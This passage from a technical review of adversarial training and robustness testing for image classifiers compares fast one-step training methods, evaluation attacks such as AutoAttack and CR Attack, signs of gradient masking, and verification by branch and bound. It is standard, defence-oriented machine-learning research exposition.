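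Among the remedies, adding noise offers the best trade-off between training time and robustness. N-FGSM took about as long as plain FGSM and matched GradAlign to within half a point on the two CIFAR datasets, in about a third of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took even longer than PGD and produced a less robust model than N-FGSM. FGSM-PGI took about a third longer than FGSM and scored two points higher than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet it needed 18.6 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 4.6 for FGSM and LIET.

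The two PGD rows show results with and without weight averaging. Pan and Yao report a six-point difference between them, although they write that they applied averaging to every method. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights and moves it a small fraction of the way towards the current weights after each update. With the benchmark's decay rate of 0.9995, the copy reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10.

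The plain PGD run almost certainly did not use averaging. On all three datasets, it used 0.08 to 0.09 gigabytes less memory than the averaged run, and also less than plain FGSM, as expected if it kept no second copy for averaging. Pan also describes the benchmark's FGSM result as rescued by averaging, so the fast methods did use it.

Against PGD training with averaging, the best one-step methods are 0.4 points behind on CIFAR-10 (NuAT, at 50.1%), 0.3 behind on CIFAR-100, and 0.1 ahead on Tiny-ImageNet. The benchmark paper concludes that good one-step methods match or surpass PGD training, and several do beat plain PGD by more than five points on CIFAR-10, but in that comparison only the one-step methods use averaging. FGSM's 37.3% also overstates how well ordinary FGSM training works, because averaging and the choice of checkpoint recover a usable model from a run that may have collapsed.

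### Unreliable runs

Averages over three seeds hide the main risk of one-step training, which is that individual runs can fail. ELLE, which penalises nonlinearity with less computation than GradAlign, averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give those figures. NuAT, which penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and altered images, had the highest CIFAR-10 score of any one-step method but scored only 14.4% on CIFAR-100 and 10.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, well below plain FGSM.

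A remedy that works in its original tests may not work elsewhere. The 2025 work on abnormal adversarial examples reports that penalising them eliminates the collapse with negligible extra computation. In the benchmark, N-FGSM with this penalty reached 47.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly below N-FGSM alone, and averaged 8.7% on Tiny-ImageNet with a standard deviation of 11.7. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) also notes that many fast methods can still collapse.

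Failed runs increase training time. If a fraction p of runs collapse and the developer repeats each failed run until it succeeds, the expected time is the length of one run divided by 1 − p. At p = 0.5, a method that takes one hour per run needs two hours on average, about as long as a PGD run in this benchmark.

Pan tries to reduce that risk by using the averaged weights as a backup, because in some fast methods the average stays robust while the current weights collapse. Training resets the current weights to the average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. With the reset, none of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and AutoAttack accuracy was 50.5%, whereas two of four runs collapsed without it. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD.

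Pan points out that four successful runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. The results are also sensitive to the reset threshold. When Pan raised it to 10 points, the reset came one epoch later in one run, after the average had also deteriorated, and the model finished at 7.9%. The reset did not rescue plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights. Pan chose the loss weights through small sweeps on each dataset, so the method's leads of about half a point over LIET are less convincing than the absence of collapsed runs.

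### Does a stronger attack make a more robust model?

The best choice of attack depends strongly on the perturbation limit, ε. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests on CIFAR-10, FGSM, Free and PGD training all gave similar robustness up to ε = 6/255. At 16/255, even with early stopping, FGSM with a random start reached 22.2% robust accuracy and ten-step PGD reached 30.7%. The loss is less linear over a larger range of perturbations, so a single-step attack misses more adversarial examples.

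On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, the budgets most often used there. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs, but FGSM without one did not. The experiments used too few seeds to explain this reversal.

Once the attack is adequate, other parts of training can matter more than the choice of attack. Averaging the weights raised the robust accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 44.3% to 50.5% and added about 1% to the training time. When both methods used averaging, PGD training was half a percentage point more robust than LIET training but took 2.7 times as long.

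Averaging probably helps because it reduces robust overfitting, a gradual decline in robust accuracy on test images as training continues. This decline also occurs with strong attacks, so adding PGD steps does not prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion regard it as a separate problem from catastrophic overfitting, because models trained with GradAlign became slightly less robust after 30 epochs without collapsing. A developer with spare computing time should probably try averaging and checkpoint selection before adding attack steps.

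Some researchers weaken the training attack. Friendly adversarial training stops PGD soon after the model makes an error, so the model trains on examples just beyond its decision boundary instead of the worst ones within the perturbation limit. This can save steps and may help the model keep its accuracy on clean images.

SSAT, by Kim, Lee and Lee, applies a related idea to FGSM by scaling each perturbation down to the smallest size that fools the model. In the benchmark, it reached 84.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.4% for PGD with averaging, but only 38.3% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 50.5%. On CIFAR-100, the gap in robust accuracy was 8 points. These results don't rule out a friendly version of PGD, because SSAT takes only one gradient step, but they show that milder examples can improve clean accuracy while greatly reducing robustness.

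Results from the largest models are little help in choosing an attack, because other differences between the models could account for an improvement. According to Pan and Yao, the leading entries on public leaderboards use different and often larger networks, and many now train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Pan and Yao also warn that synthetic images closely resembling the test set may inflate robustness scores.

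Training time matters even more at that scale. At the benchmark's speeds on CIFAR-10, one pass over 100 million images of the same size would take about 39 hours with PGD and 11 with FGSM, even on a network as small as ResNet-18. The 2026 comparisons stop at Tiny-ImageNet, so it is still unclear whether one-step training works as well as PGD training on much larger models.

### C&W, DDN and Wasserstein attacks

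Training on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs requires 1.5 million adversarial examples. Brunner and colleagues measured 396 seconds per example for C&W in ℓ∞, so generating them all one after another would take about 19 years.

The figure shouldn't be used as a forecast, because the speed of nominally the same attack can differ greatly between tests. PGD took about 4 seconds per image in the test that produced this figure. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a PGD run processed 49,000 training images 100 times in 6,954 seconds, including the weight updates. That is about 1.4 milliseconds per example, or almost 3,000 times faster.

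C&W is too slow for adversarial training. Even at the speed that Rony and colleagues achieved on a small network, generating 1.5 million examples would take a month. C&W uses tens of thousands of gradient steps per image, so training with it would take over 3,000 times as long as training with ten-step PGD.

C&W also looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, whereas the min-max objective calls for the perturbation within ε that maximizes the loss. If the nearest error is at 2/255 and ε is 8/255, C&W returns the example at 2/255, where the model is only just wrong. PGD continues towards the edge of the ε-box, where the loss may be much higher. If the nearest error is at 12/255, C&W uses its whole search to find an example outside the box.

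Minimum-norm attacks can still suit adversarial training if they are fast enough, as DDN was for Rony and colleagues. Even so, at 100 steps per attack, their 30 adversarial epochs would take as much computation as 3,030 ordinary ones. The approach makes sense for an ℓ2 budget on a small dataset, but PGD in ℓ2 is the simpler choice for most projects.

The slower Wasserstein attack may be worth using, but only if the model has to withstand small shifts in the position of bright areas. Moving a bright edge sideways by one pixel can change a few pixel values from 0 to 1, which is far outside an ℓ∞ box of 8/255. Training with ℓ∞ PGD never includes such an image, so it provides no direct protection against it. If such shifts are not a realistic threat, the time would be better spent on the norm that matters for the application.

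### Should a trainer use black-box attacks?

A black-box attack that is fast and successful on an undefended model may still be unsuitable for training. As training progresses, more images withstand the attack, and each of those uses up the whole query limit. Square Attack, for example, was much faster than PGD on an undefended CIFAR-10 model in the test by Brunner and colleagues, but it would slow down during training.

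Suppose an attack is limited to 1,000 queries per image and fails on half of the images. It then averages at least 500 queries per image. If a forward pass takes a third as long as a forward-backward pair, 500 queries take as long as about 167 pairs, compared with 10 for ten-step PGD. A lower limit would reduce the time but also weaken the attack. Label-only attacks are even slower because they need thousands of queries to find a small perturbation.

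The trainer has no reason to use the extra computation that black-box attacks require, because robustness to white-box attacks also covers black-box ones. The trainer already runs backward passes through the model to update the weights, and one such pass also gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value.

The best argument for black-box attacks is that they fail in different ways from gradient attacks. In catastrophic overfitting, a model learns to defeat one gradient attack, but its distorted gradients wouldn't mislead an attack that searches at random. On models without this problem, though, the variety seems to add little. Pan found that FAB and Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.02 points after the two versions of Auto-PGD in AutoAttack had run. A developer worried about gradient masking can check for it by running Square Attack on a few hundred images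 between epochs, which avoids slowing every update. Adversarial examples made with other models also add variety with little computation, since the trainer can generate them once and reuse them.

Some systems have parts that no gradient can pass through, such as a decision tree or a step that rounds pixels to a few levels. A black-box attack may be the only way to attack the whole system directly during training. But a smooth approximation of that part might allow PGD, and is worth trying first because a rough gradient from one backward pass can replace hundreds of queries.

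## Which attacks suit testing a finished model?

AutoAttack is the best default test for a finished image classifier, although faster attacks can often show that a model fails without the need to run AutoAttack. If a model randomises its outputs, cleans up its inputs or has no useful gradients, AutoAttack can overestimate its robustness, so the tester also needs an attack designed for that defence.

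### Why the training attack is a poor test

During adversarial training, a model can lower its loss by becoming robust or by making the training attack fail. Rerunning the same attack afterwards can't show which happened. In the catastrophic overfitting run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked, accuracy was 86.7% under FGSM, the training attack, and 0% under PGD.

Smaller overestimates are common even in models that resist PGD. The table shows the robust accuracy of six kinds of CIFAR-10 model from the FastAT Benchmark of Pan and Yao:

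| Training | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-PGI | 56.4% | 55.8% | 49.9% |
| LIET | 56.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| PGD, weight averaging | 55.1% | 54.2% | 50.5% |
| PGD | 48.4% | 46.3% | 44.3% |
| Free | 49.3% | 48.8% | 44.3% |
| SSAT | 52.4% | 51.5% | 38.3% |

Forty more steps of PGD lowered the FGSM-PGI model's robust accuracy by 0.6 points, and switching to AutoAttack lowered it by another 5.9. The choice of attack also changes how training methods rank. SSAT is 3 points ahead of Free training under 10-step PGD but 6 points behind it under AutoAttack. LIET leads averaged PGD training by 1.8 points under 50-step PGD but trails it by 0.5 under AutoAttack.

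For every model in the table, 50-step PGD misses some errors that AutoAttack finds. These gaps are smallest for the two PGD-trained models, so they don't come only from models learning to resist their own training attack.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term obfuscated gradients for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. They describe three causes:

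- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds pixels to a few levels or because its arithmetic is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence randomises the network or the input.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence passes the input through many rounds of computation, which makes the network extremely deep in effect.

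They also list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack should be stronger, so it has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has more information.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within ε, with 100,000 or more points, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
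- A much larger ε doesn't produce a much higher success rate.

A rough check against published results suggests that when a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, there is strong reason to suspect that the model's robustness has been overstated. Croce and Hein attacked 28 CIFAR-10 models from published defences at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. On seven of them, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, succeeded more often than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss. The robust accuracy originally reported for six of these seven was overstated by more than 10 points. The same was true of four of the other 21, so a model's reported robustness can still be wrong when the black-box attack does no better.

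### Defences that failed after publication

Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that attackers could evade ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy when attacked without the adversarial training that some of the papers had combined them with.

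The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and neither obfuscated its gradients. One was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, who had already checked their model for all five warning signs. Athalye and colleagues measured the model's robust accuracy at 47%. AutoAttack later reduced it only to 44%.

Testing with an adaptive attack, one designed for the defence in question, became standard advice, but defences kept failing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences from major conferences, even though the developers had tried to use adaptive attacks. The typical test was incomplete because the attack didn't target the part of the defence that mattered.

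*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that the same cycle continues. According to the paper, adversarial training is still robust in tests, but it scales poorly to larger models, doesn't protect against types of change absent from training, and lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

### What AutoAttack runs

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning, because they found that even researchers who tried to follow published testing guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

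| Attack | Limit per image | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | Any error within ε |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | 9 runs of 100 steps | One wrong class per run |
| FAB, targeted | 9 runs of 100 steps | The closest error towards each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | Any error within ε, without gradients |

A targeted attack can cover every wrong answer on CIFAR-10 with nine target classes. On larger datasets, targeting only the nine highest-scoring wrong classes keeps the computation from growing with the number of classes. The untargeted version of FAB computes a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much time and memory on ImageNet.

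AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks fools the model, so attacking that image again would not change the result. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, measured how many passes AutoAttack makes. Their counts match a procedure that runs the attacks in the table's order and gives each one only the images that no earlier attack has broken.

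Testing an image that survives every attack takes roughly 7,900 forward and 2,000 backward passes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while testing one that the first attack breaks takes at most about 200 passes in total. The average number of passes per image therefore rises almost in proportion to robust accuracy. A CIFAR-10 model with 73.7% robust accuracy took 5,810 forward passes per image, and a CIFAR-100 model with 31.1% took 2,456.

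The order in which attacks run matters most for weak models. On a CIFAR-10 defence by Chan and co-authors, Square Attack alone leaves 71.4% of images unbroken, so running it first would take at least 3,570 queries per test image on average. Running both versions of Auto-PGD first leaves at most 0.5% of images unbroken, so Square Attack then takes fewer than 30 queries per test image on average.

Testing very robust models still takes a long time. Pan and colleagues report 114.6 and 177.0 hours on one V100 graphics card for the top two CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack. These models are also large, which slows every pass.

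### Re-testing published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models whose outputs don't vary between runs. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than in the paper that introduced the model. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The largest was for an MNIST defence by Taghanaki and co-authors, where robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. For the exception, a defence by Qin and co-authors, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher.

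They also tested randomised defences in nine settings with a modified version of AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven.

The individual attacks show why variety matters. Each cell in this table gives the robust accuracy that one attack, or all four together, left on a model with an ℓ∞ defence. Apart from the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, all are CIFAR-10 models:

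| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang et al. | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Chan et al. | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Xiao et al. | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

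Targeted Auto-PGD is the most reliable of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Across all 49 models, it was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best single attack, while cross-entropy Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack were up to 89, 59 and 70 points behind. Combining attacks helps even when their success rates are similar. On the Wang and Zhang model, targeted Auto-PGD and FAB break partly different images, so AutoAttack lowers accuracy by over two points more than either does alone.

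On models without gradient masking, most of this variety is redundant. Pan and colleagues tested a robust CIFAR-10 model. Targeted Auto-PGD alone left 67.78% of images unbroken and the full AutoAttack left 67.73%, so the other three attacks broke only 5 more images in 10,000, although Square Attack accounted for nearly two thirds of the forward passes. Adding different attacks mainly guards against masking, which a tester can rarely rule out in advance.

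### CR Attack, a faster test

Pan and Yao also report scores under CR Attack, short for Constraint Relaxation Attack, in the FastAT Benchmark. Pan, Yao and three colleagues had developed it as a faster alternative to AutoAttack. It temporarily lets the search go beyond ε, which can help it leave a poor region of the permitted box:

1. Run PGD on the image, then rank the wrong classes by the probabilities that the model gives them at the end of the run.
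2. Return to the original image and aim at the highest-ranked class for up to 150 steps. Start with a step size α of ε/2 and halve it every 30 steps.
3. During the first ten steps of each 30, allow changes of up to ε + α. Later in each 30, limit the change to ε − α for a single step. At all other times, use the ordinary limit of ε.
4. After every step, clip a copy of the image to ε. Stop if the model misclassifies the copy.
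5. If no step succeeds, repeat the search for a few more classes.

With ε at 8/255, the first ten steps can reach 12/255. The attack has five restarts, but from the second one onwards it attacks only the images that it nearly made the model misclassify on the previous attempt.

Pan and colleagues compared CR Attack with AutoAttack on 105 models from RobustBench. CR Attack found more errors on 95 of them, with 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes on average. On the top CIFAR-10 model, CR Attack used 108 forward and 65 backward passes per image and reduced robust accuracy to 73.59%, compared with 73.71% for AutoAttack.

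CR Attack's extra successes are few, but not all of them come down to AutoAttack's choice of random seed. On one model, CR Attack broke 18 images that AutoAttack had missed. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those images with 100 different random seeds, and it never broke 10 of them.

They consider the relaxed limit fundamental to both the strength and the speed of the attack, but their evidence for speed is weaker. Without relaxation, the attack left the top model with 73.71% accuracy, the same as AutoAttack did, so the relaxed limit explains the small gain in strength. Most of the time saved probably comes from targeting only a few classes, skipping images that seem too hard to attack, and leaving out random search.

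### Where CR Attack and AutoAttack disagree

In the FastAT Benchmark, the two tests usually agree to within about 0.2 points. For FGSM-PGI on CIFAR-10, both give 49.9%. The clearest exceptions are:

| Training and dataset | PGD, 50 steps | CR Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLE, CIFAR-10 | 47.2% | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| NuAT, CIFAR-100 | 21.6% | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| PGD, CIFAR-100 | 25.8% | 20.8% | 21.4% |

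CR Attack is slightly stronger on the PGD-trained model and much weaker on the other two. The ELLE averages include the run that apparently collapsed. If the other two runs gave equal results, the model from that run scored about 37% under 50-step PGD and 25% under CR Attack, compared with 3% under AutoAttack.

The likely reason is that CR Attack relies entirely on gradients, so a model with misleading gradients can defeat it. The comparison on 105 models could easily miss this weakness, because those models came from a leaderboard that ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack. CR Attack is therefore good for comparing versions of a model during development, but a tester should confirm the final result with an attack that doesn't use gradients.

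### Other attempts to shorten or strengthen the test

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* that AutoAttack takes about 100 times as much computation as 20-step PGD. Their attack ranks the possible target classes and tries only the most promising ones. They report results comparable to AutoAttack's in 3% of the time.

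*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes an attack that saves time by learning good starting directions for each model and dropping images that look hard to attack. Dropping hard images gives the others more steps within the same total, but it may leave a few errors undiscovered. AutoAttack instead drops images it has already attacked successfully, which can't change the result.

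A better loss function could improve a gradient attack without adding any steps, but it can't recover a gradient that the defence has removed. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines how rounding errors and numbers too small for the computer to store distort the cross-entropy gradient, and derives a scaling factor that minimises the error. It reports stronger attacks with this factor on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than with cross-entropy, the CW loss or DLR.

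### Where a fixed ensemble falls short

AutoAttack measures robustness at one ε at a time, and conclusions can depend heavily on which one. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied defences that stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training images. For each percentage point drop in successful reconstructions, robust accuracy fell by 0.31 to 5.4 points, depending on the size of the adversarial change. A tester who uses several values of ε should start with the smallest, because an adversarial example found there is also valid at every larger one.

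AutoAttack's fixed settings can also be too weak. On the Xiao model, whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 18.5%. Croce and Hein then ran Square Attack alone with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, which reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

Randomised defences need a different procedure because a single gradient may point the wrong way. If the true derivative for a pixel is 0.1 and randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, one measurement has the right sign about 60% of the time, and the average of 20 about 87%. Athalye and colleagues attack the average prediction over the random choices, a method called expectation over transformation. Croce and Hein did this for three of the six randomised models, averaging 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD, which takes about 20 times as much computation as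 using one. They attacked the other three without averaging because randomness had little effect on them.

The averaged attacks excluded FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can undo the error. They used the untargeted losses. Cross-entropy did slightly better than DLR, probably because it keeps lowering the model's confidence in the right class, which makes the error more likely to persist on the next random draw.

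### Attacks designed for the defence

Some defences clean an image before classifying it, for instance by removing noise or rounding pixels. A step that rounds each pixel to the nearest quarter would turn 0.47 into 0.50. A tiny change to the pixel leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient through this step is zero. A gradient attack then has no direction in which to change the image, even if the classifier itself has no protection.

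Athalye and colleagues avoid the problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence in the forward pass but replaces the cleaning step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If cleaning barely changes the image, the simplest approximation assumes it does nothing. In the example, the attack computes the classifier's gradient at 0.50 and applies it to the original pixel at 0.47. This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the approximation in both passes works much worse or not at all.

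Other defences clean the image with a long optimisation loop, which makes gradients vanish or explode. The attack can avoid needing a gradient through the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. It represents the image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function that produces only such images, and optimises z.

None of these methods works on every defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". AutoAttack and CR Attack automate the settings of known attacks, but a person still has to work out which part of a new defence makes those attacks fail. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020, before AI agents could write and run attack code by themselves, so their conclusion may no longer hold for simpler defences.

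Human time is often the main resource needed to test a finished model. Carlini and colleagues note that Athalye's team took five times as long to reimplement the ICLR 2018 defences as to evaluate them. Developers can save outside testers most of that work by publishing their code and trained model.

### A test procedure in order of cost

Before testing, the developer should set the norm, the value of ε and the lowest acceptable robust accuracy. The pass counts below combine forward and backward passes, and come from the settings above and from Pan and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR and ImageNet.

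| Stage | Attack | Images | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FGSM, then 20-step PGD | 1,000 | 42 |
| 2 | CR Attack | The same 1,000 | About 130 to 260 |
| 3 | Square Attack | Those still unbroken | Up to 5,000 |
| 4 | AutoAttack | Full test set | About 3,000 to 7,300 |
| 5 | Attack designed for the defence | Depends on the attack | Depends on the attack |

Running AutoAttack on the full test set takes most of the computation. For a CIFAR-10 model with 50% robust accuracy, it takes about 50 million passes over the 10,000 test images, while the earlier steps take fewer than 3 million in total.

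The tester can also use these attacks to check for the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues describe. PGD should succeed more often than FGSM, and robust accuracy should fall to zero as ε grows. If Square Attack, a black-box attack, is stronger than PGD, that is another warning sign. Random sampling is best limited to about ten images, because 100,000 samples per image would already take a million forward passes.

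Carlini and colleagues provide a longer checklist but call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They warn that following it without considering how the specific defence works is likely to be counterproductive. A failed check usually means the attack needs fixing, and testers shouldn't trust the measured robust accuracy until they find the cause.

The tester can stop as soon as robust accuracy falls clearly below the acceptable level, because stronger attacks could only lower it further. A model that stays above that level still needs testing with stronger attacks. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a result within about 3 points of the acceptable level needs more images.

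A model passes only if its accuracy stays above the limit under AutoAttack on the full test set, it shows no unexplained warning sign, and the last new kind of attack lowers its accuracy by no more than a margin chosen in advance, such as half a percentage point. If Square Attack breaks none of 500 surviving images, it would probably break fewer than 0.6% of the survivors in a larger sample, at 95% confidence. That estimate applies only to Square Attack with the same settings.

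Testing an ordinary adversarially trained network that meets these conditions may not require a specially designed attack, but testing a defence that randomises, rounds, filters or otherwise processes its inputs always does, even if AutoAttack finds few errors.

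## What can attacks contribute to a formal proof of robustness?

A successful attack disproves robustness at the input it targets, because one adversarial example within ε is a counterexample, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no such example exists. Verifiers, the programs that search for formal proofs, usually run a quick attack such as PGD first and attempt the much slower proof only if the attack fails. Some training methods also use attacks to produce networks that are easier to verify.

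### Upper and lower bounds for one pixel

Consider a classifier with two labels, one input pixel and two hidden units. Each unit applies the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If t is the change to the pixel in brightness levels, the right label leads the wrong one by

> lead = 4 − ReLU(t + 1) − 4 · ReLU(−t − 1)

At t = 0 the lead is 3, and the gradient there is negative, so FGSM increases t and finds the label change at t = 3. The nearest error is at t = −2. As t decreases from 0, the lead first rises to 4 at t = −1, then falls steeply to zero at t = −2. FGSM therefore gives an upper bound of 3 on the smallest harmful change, while the true value is 2.

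A verifier gives a lower bound on the smallest change that can alter the label. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), calculates the range of each unit from the ranges of its inputs. If ε = 1.2, the first unit is at most 2.2 and the second at most 0.2, so the lead is at least 4 − 2.2 − 0.8 = 1, and no change of up to 1.2 can alter the label. The same calculation proves robustness for every ε below 1.4, so the lower bound is 1.4.

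IBP fails above 1.4 because it assumes that both units can reach their highest values together, although the first unit is large only when t is high and the second only when t is low. Between 1.4 and 3, neither FGSM nor IBP is conclusive.

PGD can narrow this gap. At ε = 2.5, small steps lead to an error if the run starts below −1 and away from it if the run starts above −1. About 30% of random starting points lie below −1, so ten runs would find the error 97% of the time.

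### How complete verifiers work

A complete verifier closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases. In the example, both units switch at t = −1. When t is above −1, the second unit is zero and the lead is 3 − t. When t is below −1, the first unit is zero and the lead is 8 + 4t. Interval bounds are exact in both cases, and together they prove that the network withstands every change smaller than 2. For any larger ε, the case below −1 contains a counterexample.

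In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier computes a bound, and if the bound is too loose to settle the question, it splits one ReLU into its two cases and tries again on each. Most leading verifiers bound each unit with linear functions of the input instead of two fixed numbers. Linear bounds account for both units depending on the same pixel, and here they would give the exact answer without a split. In deep networks, approximation errors still build up from layer to layer, so the verifier usually has to split some units.

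Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turn the whole question into a list of constraints for a general-purpose solver. For a ReLU with input x and output y, where x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the constraints are

> y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1

Setting a = 0 forces y to be zero, and a = 1 forces y to equal x. Two further conditions require the input to stay within ε and a wrong logit to exceed the right one. Any solution is an adversarial example, so the solver proves robustness if it shows that no solution exists.

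With k such units, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of cases, so each extra unit can double the work. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Larger networks have more units, and their later layers tend to have looser bounds.

In practice, many units are stable, meaning that their input can't change sign within ε, so the solver doesn't need to split them. Training affects how many units are unstable. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1. The one trained to be easy to verify had an average of 121 unstable units per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify. The one trained with PGD had 546 and took 136 seconds. Even 121 units allow about 10³⁶ combinations, but the solver explored an average of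 only two subproblems per image, because its bounds settled most images without a split.

Running an attack first avoids a long search for a proof that doesn't exist. If the search takes 100 seconds on average, a one-second attack saves time overall as long as it finds an adversarial example for more than 1% of the images.

### Early comparisons with exact answers

Two studies from 2017 measured how much attacks miss. They are dated, since the networks were tiny and verifiers have improved greatly, but they show where attacks fall short.

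Carlini, Katz and their co-authors looked for the smallest ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes that fool an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. An adversarial example from C&W gave them an upper bound. They then used Reluplex, an early complete verifier, to check whether another existed within half that distance, and kept halving the remaining range until it was below 0.001. A good attack reduces the number of these slow queries. Starting from C&W's average ℓ∞ distance of 0.042 takes about six queries, compared with ten when starting from 1.

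They tried all nine wrong labels for ten images. The table covers only the searches that Reluplex finished before timing out:

| Network and norm | Searches finished | C&W distance | Proven minimum | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| PGD-trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| PGD-trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

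C&W came close on average, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% to 40% smaller. As in the one-pixel example, the gradient initially led away from the nearest error. Taking random steps before following the gradient didn't help much.

The study also proved that adversarial training had made this network more robust on average in the cases it could verify. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, PGD training raised the average minimum ℓ∞ distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can reduce that gain for those images and labels. In seven of the 35 cases, however, a smaller perturbation was enough to fool the PGD-trained network than the ordinary one.

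Tjeng and colleagues measured error rates at a fixed ε instead. They allowed up to 1,200 seconds per image on eight processor cores. The error rates below include images that the network misclassifies without any attack:

| Network | ReLUs | ε | Error under PGD | Error according to the verifier | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified training | 4,804 | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 3.5 |
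| MNIST, certified training | 4,804 | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 5.1 |
| MNIST, PGD training | 4,804 | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21% to 7.21% | 136 |
| MNIST, another certified method | 500 | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36% to 30.81% | 312 |
| CIFAR-10, certified training | 107,496 | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29% to 77.60% | 15 |

A range means some images were still undecided at the time limit. The smallest network took the longest, so the number of ReLUs alone predicts the time needed poorly.

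PGD's misses are a small share of all images in the first row because only 2.5% of the images were both correctly classified and vulnerable. PGD missed about 11% of those vulnerable images, and 43% on the network trained for ε = 0.4. Most of the misses were images whose nearest adversarial example lay just inside the limit, where few starting points lead to an error. More restarts would probably have found some of these examples. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit this weakness by training a network so that its nearest errors all lie just within ε.

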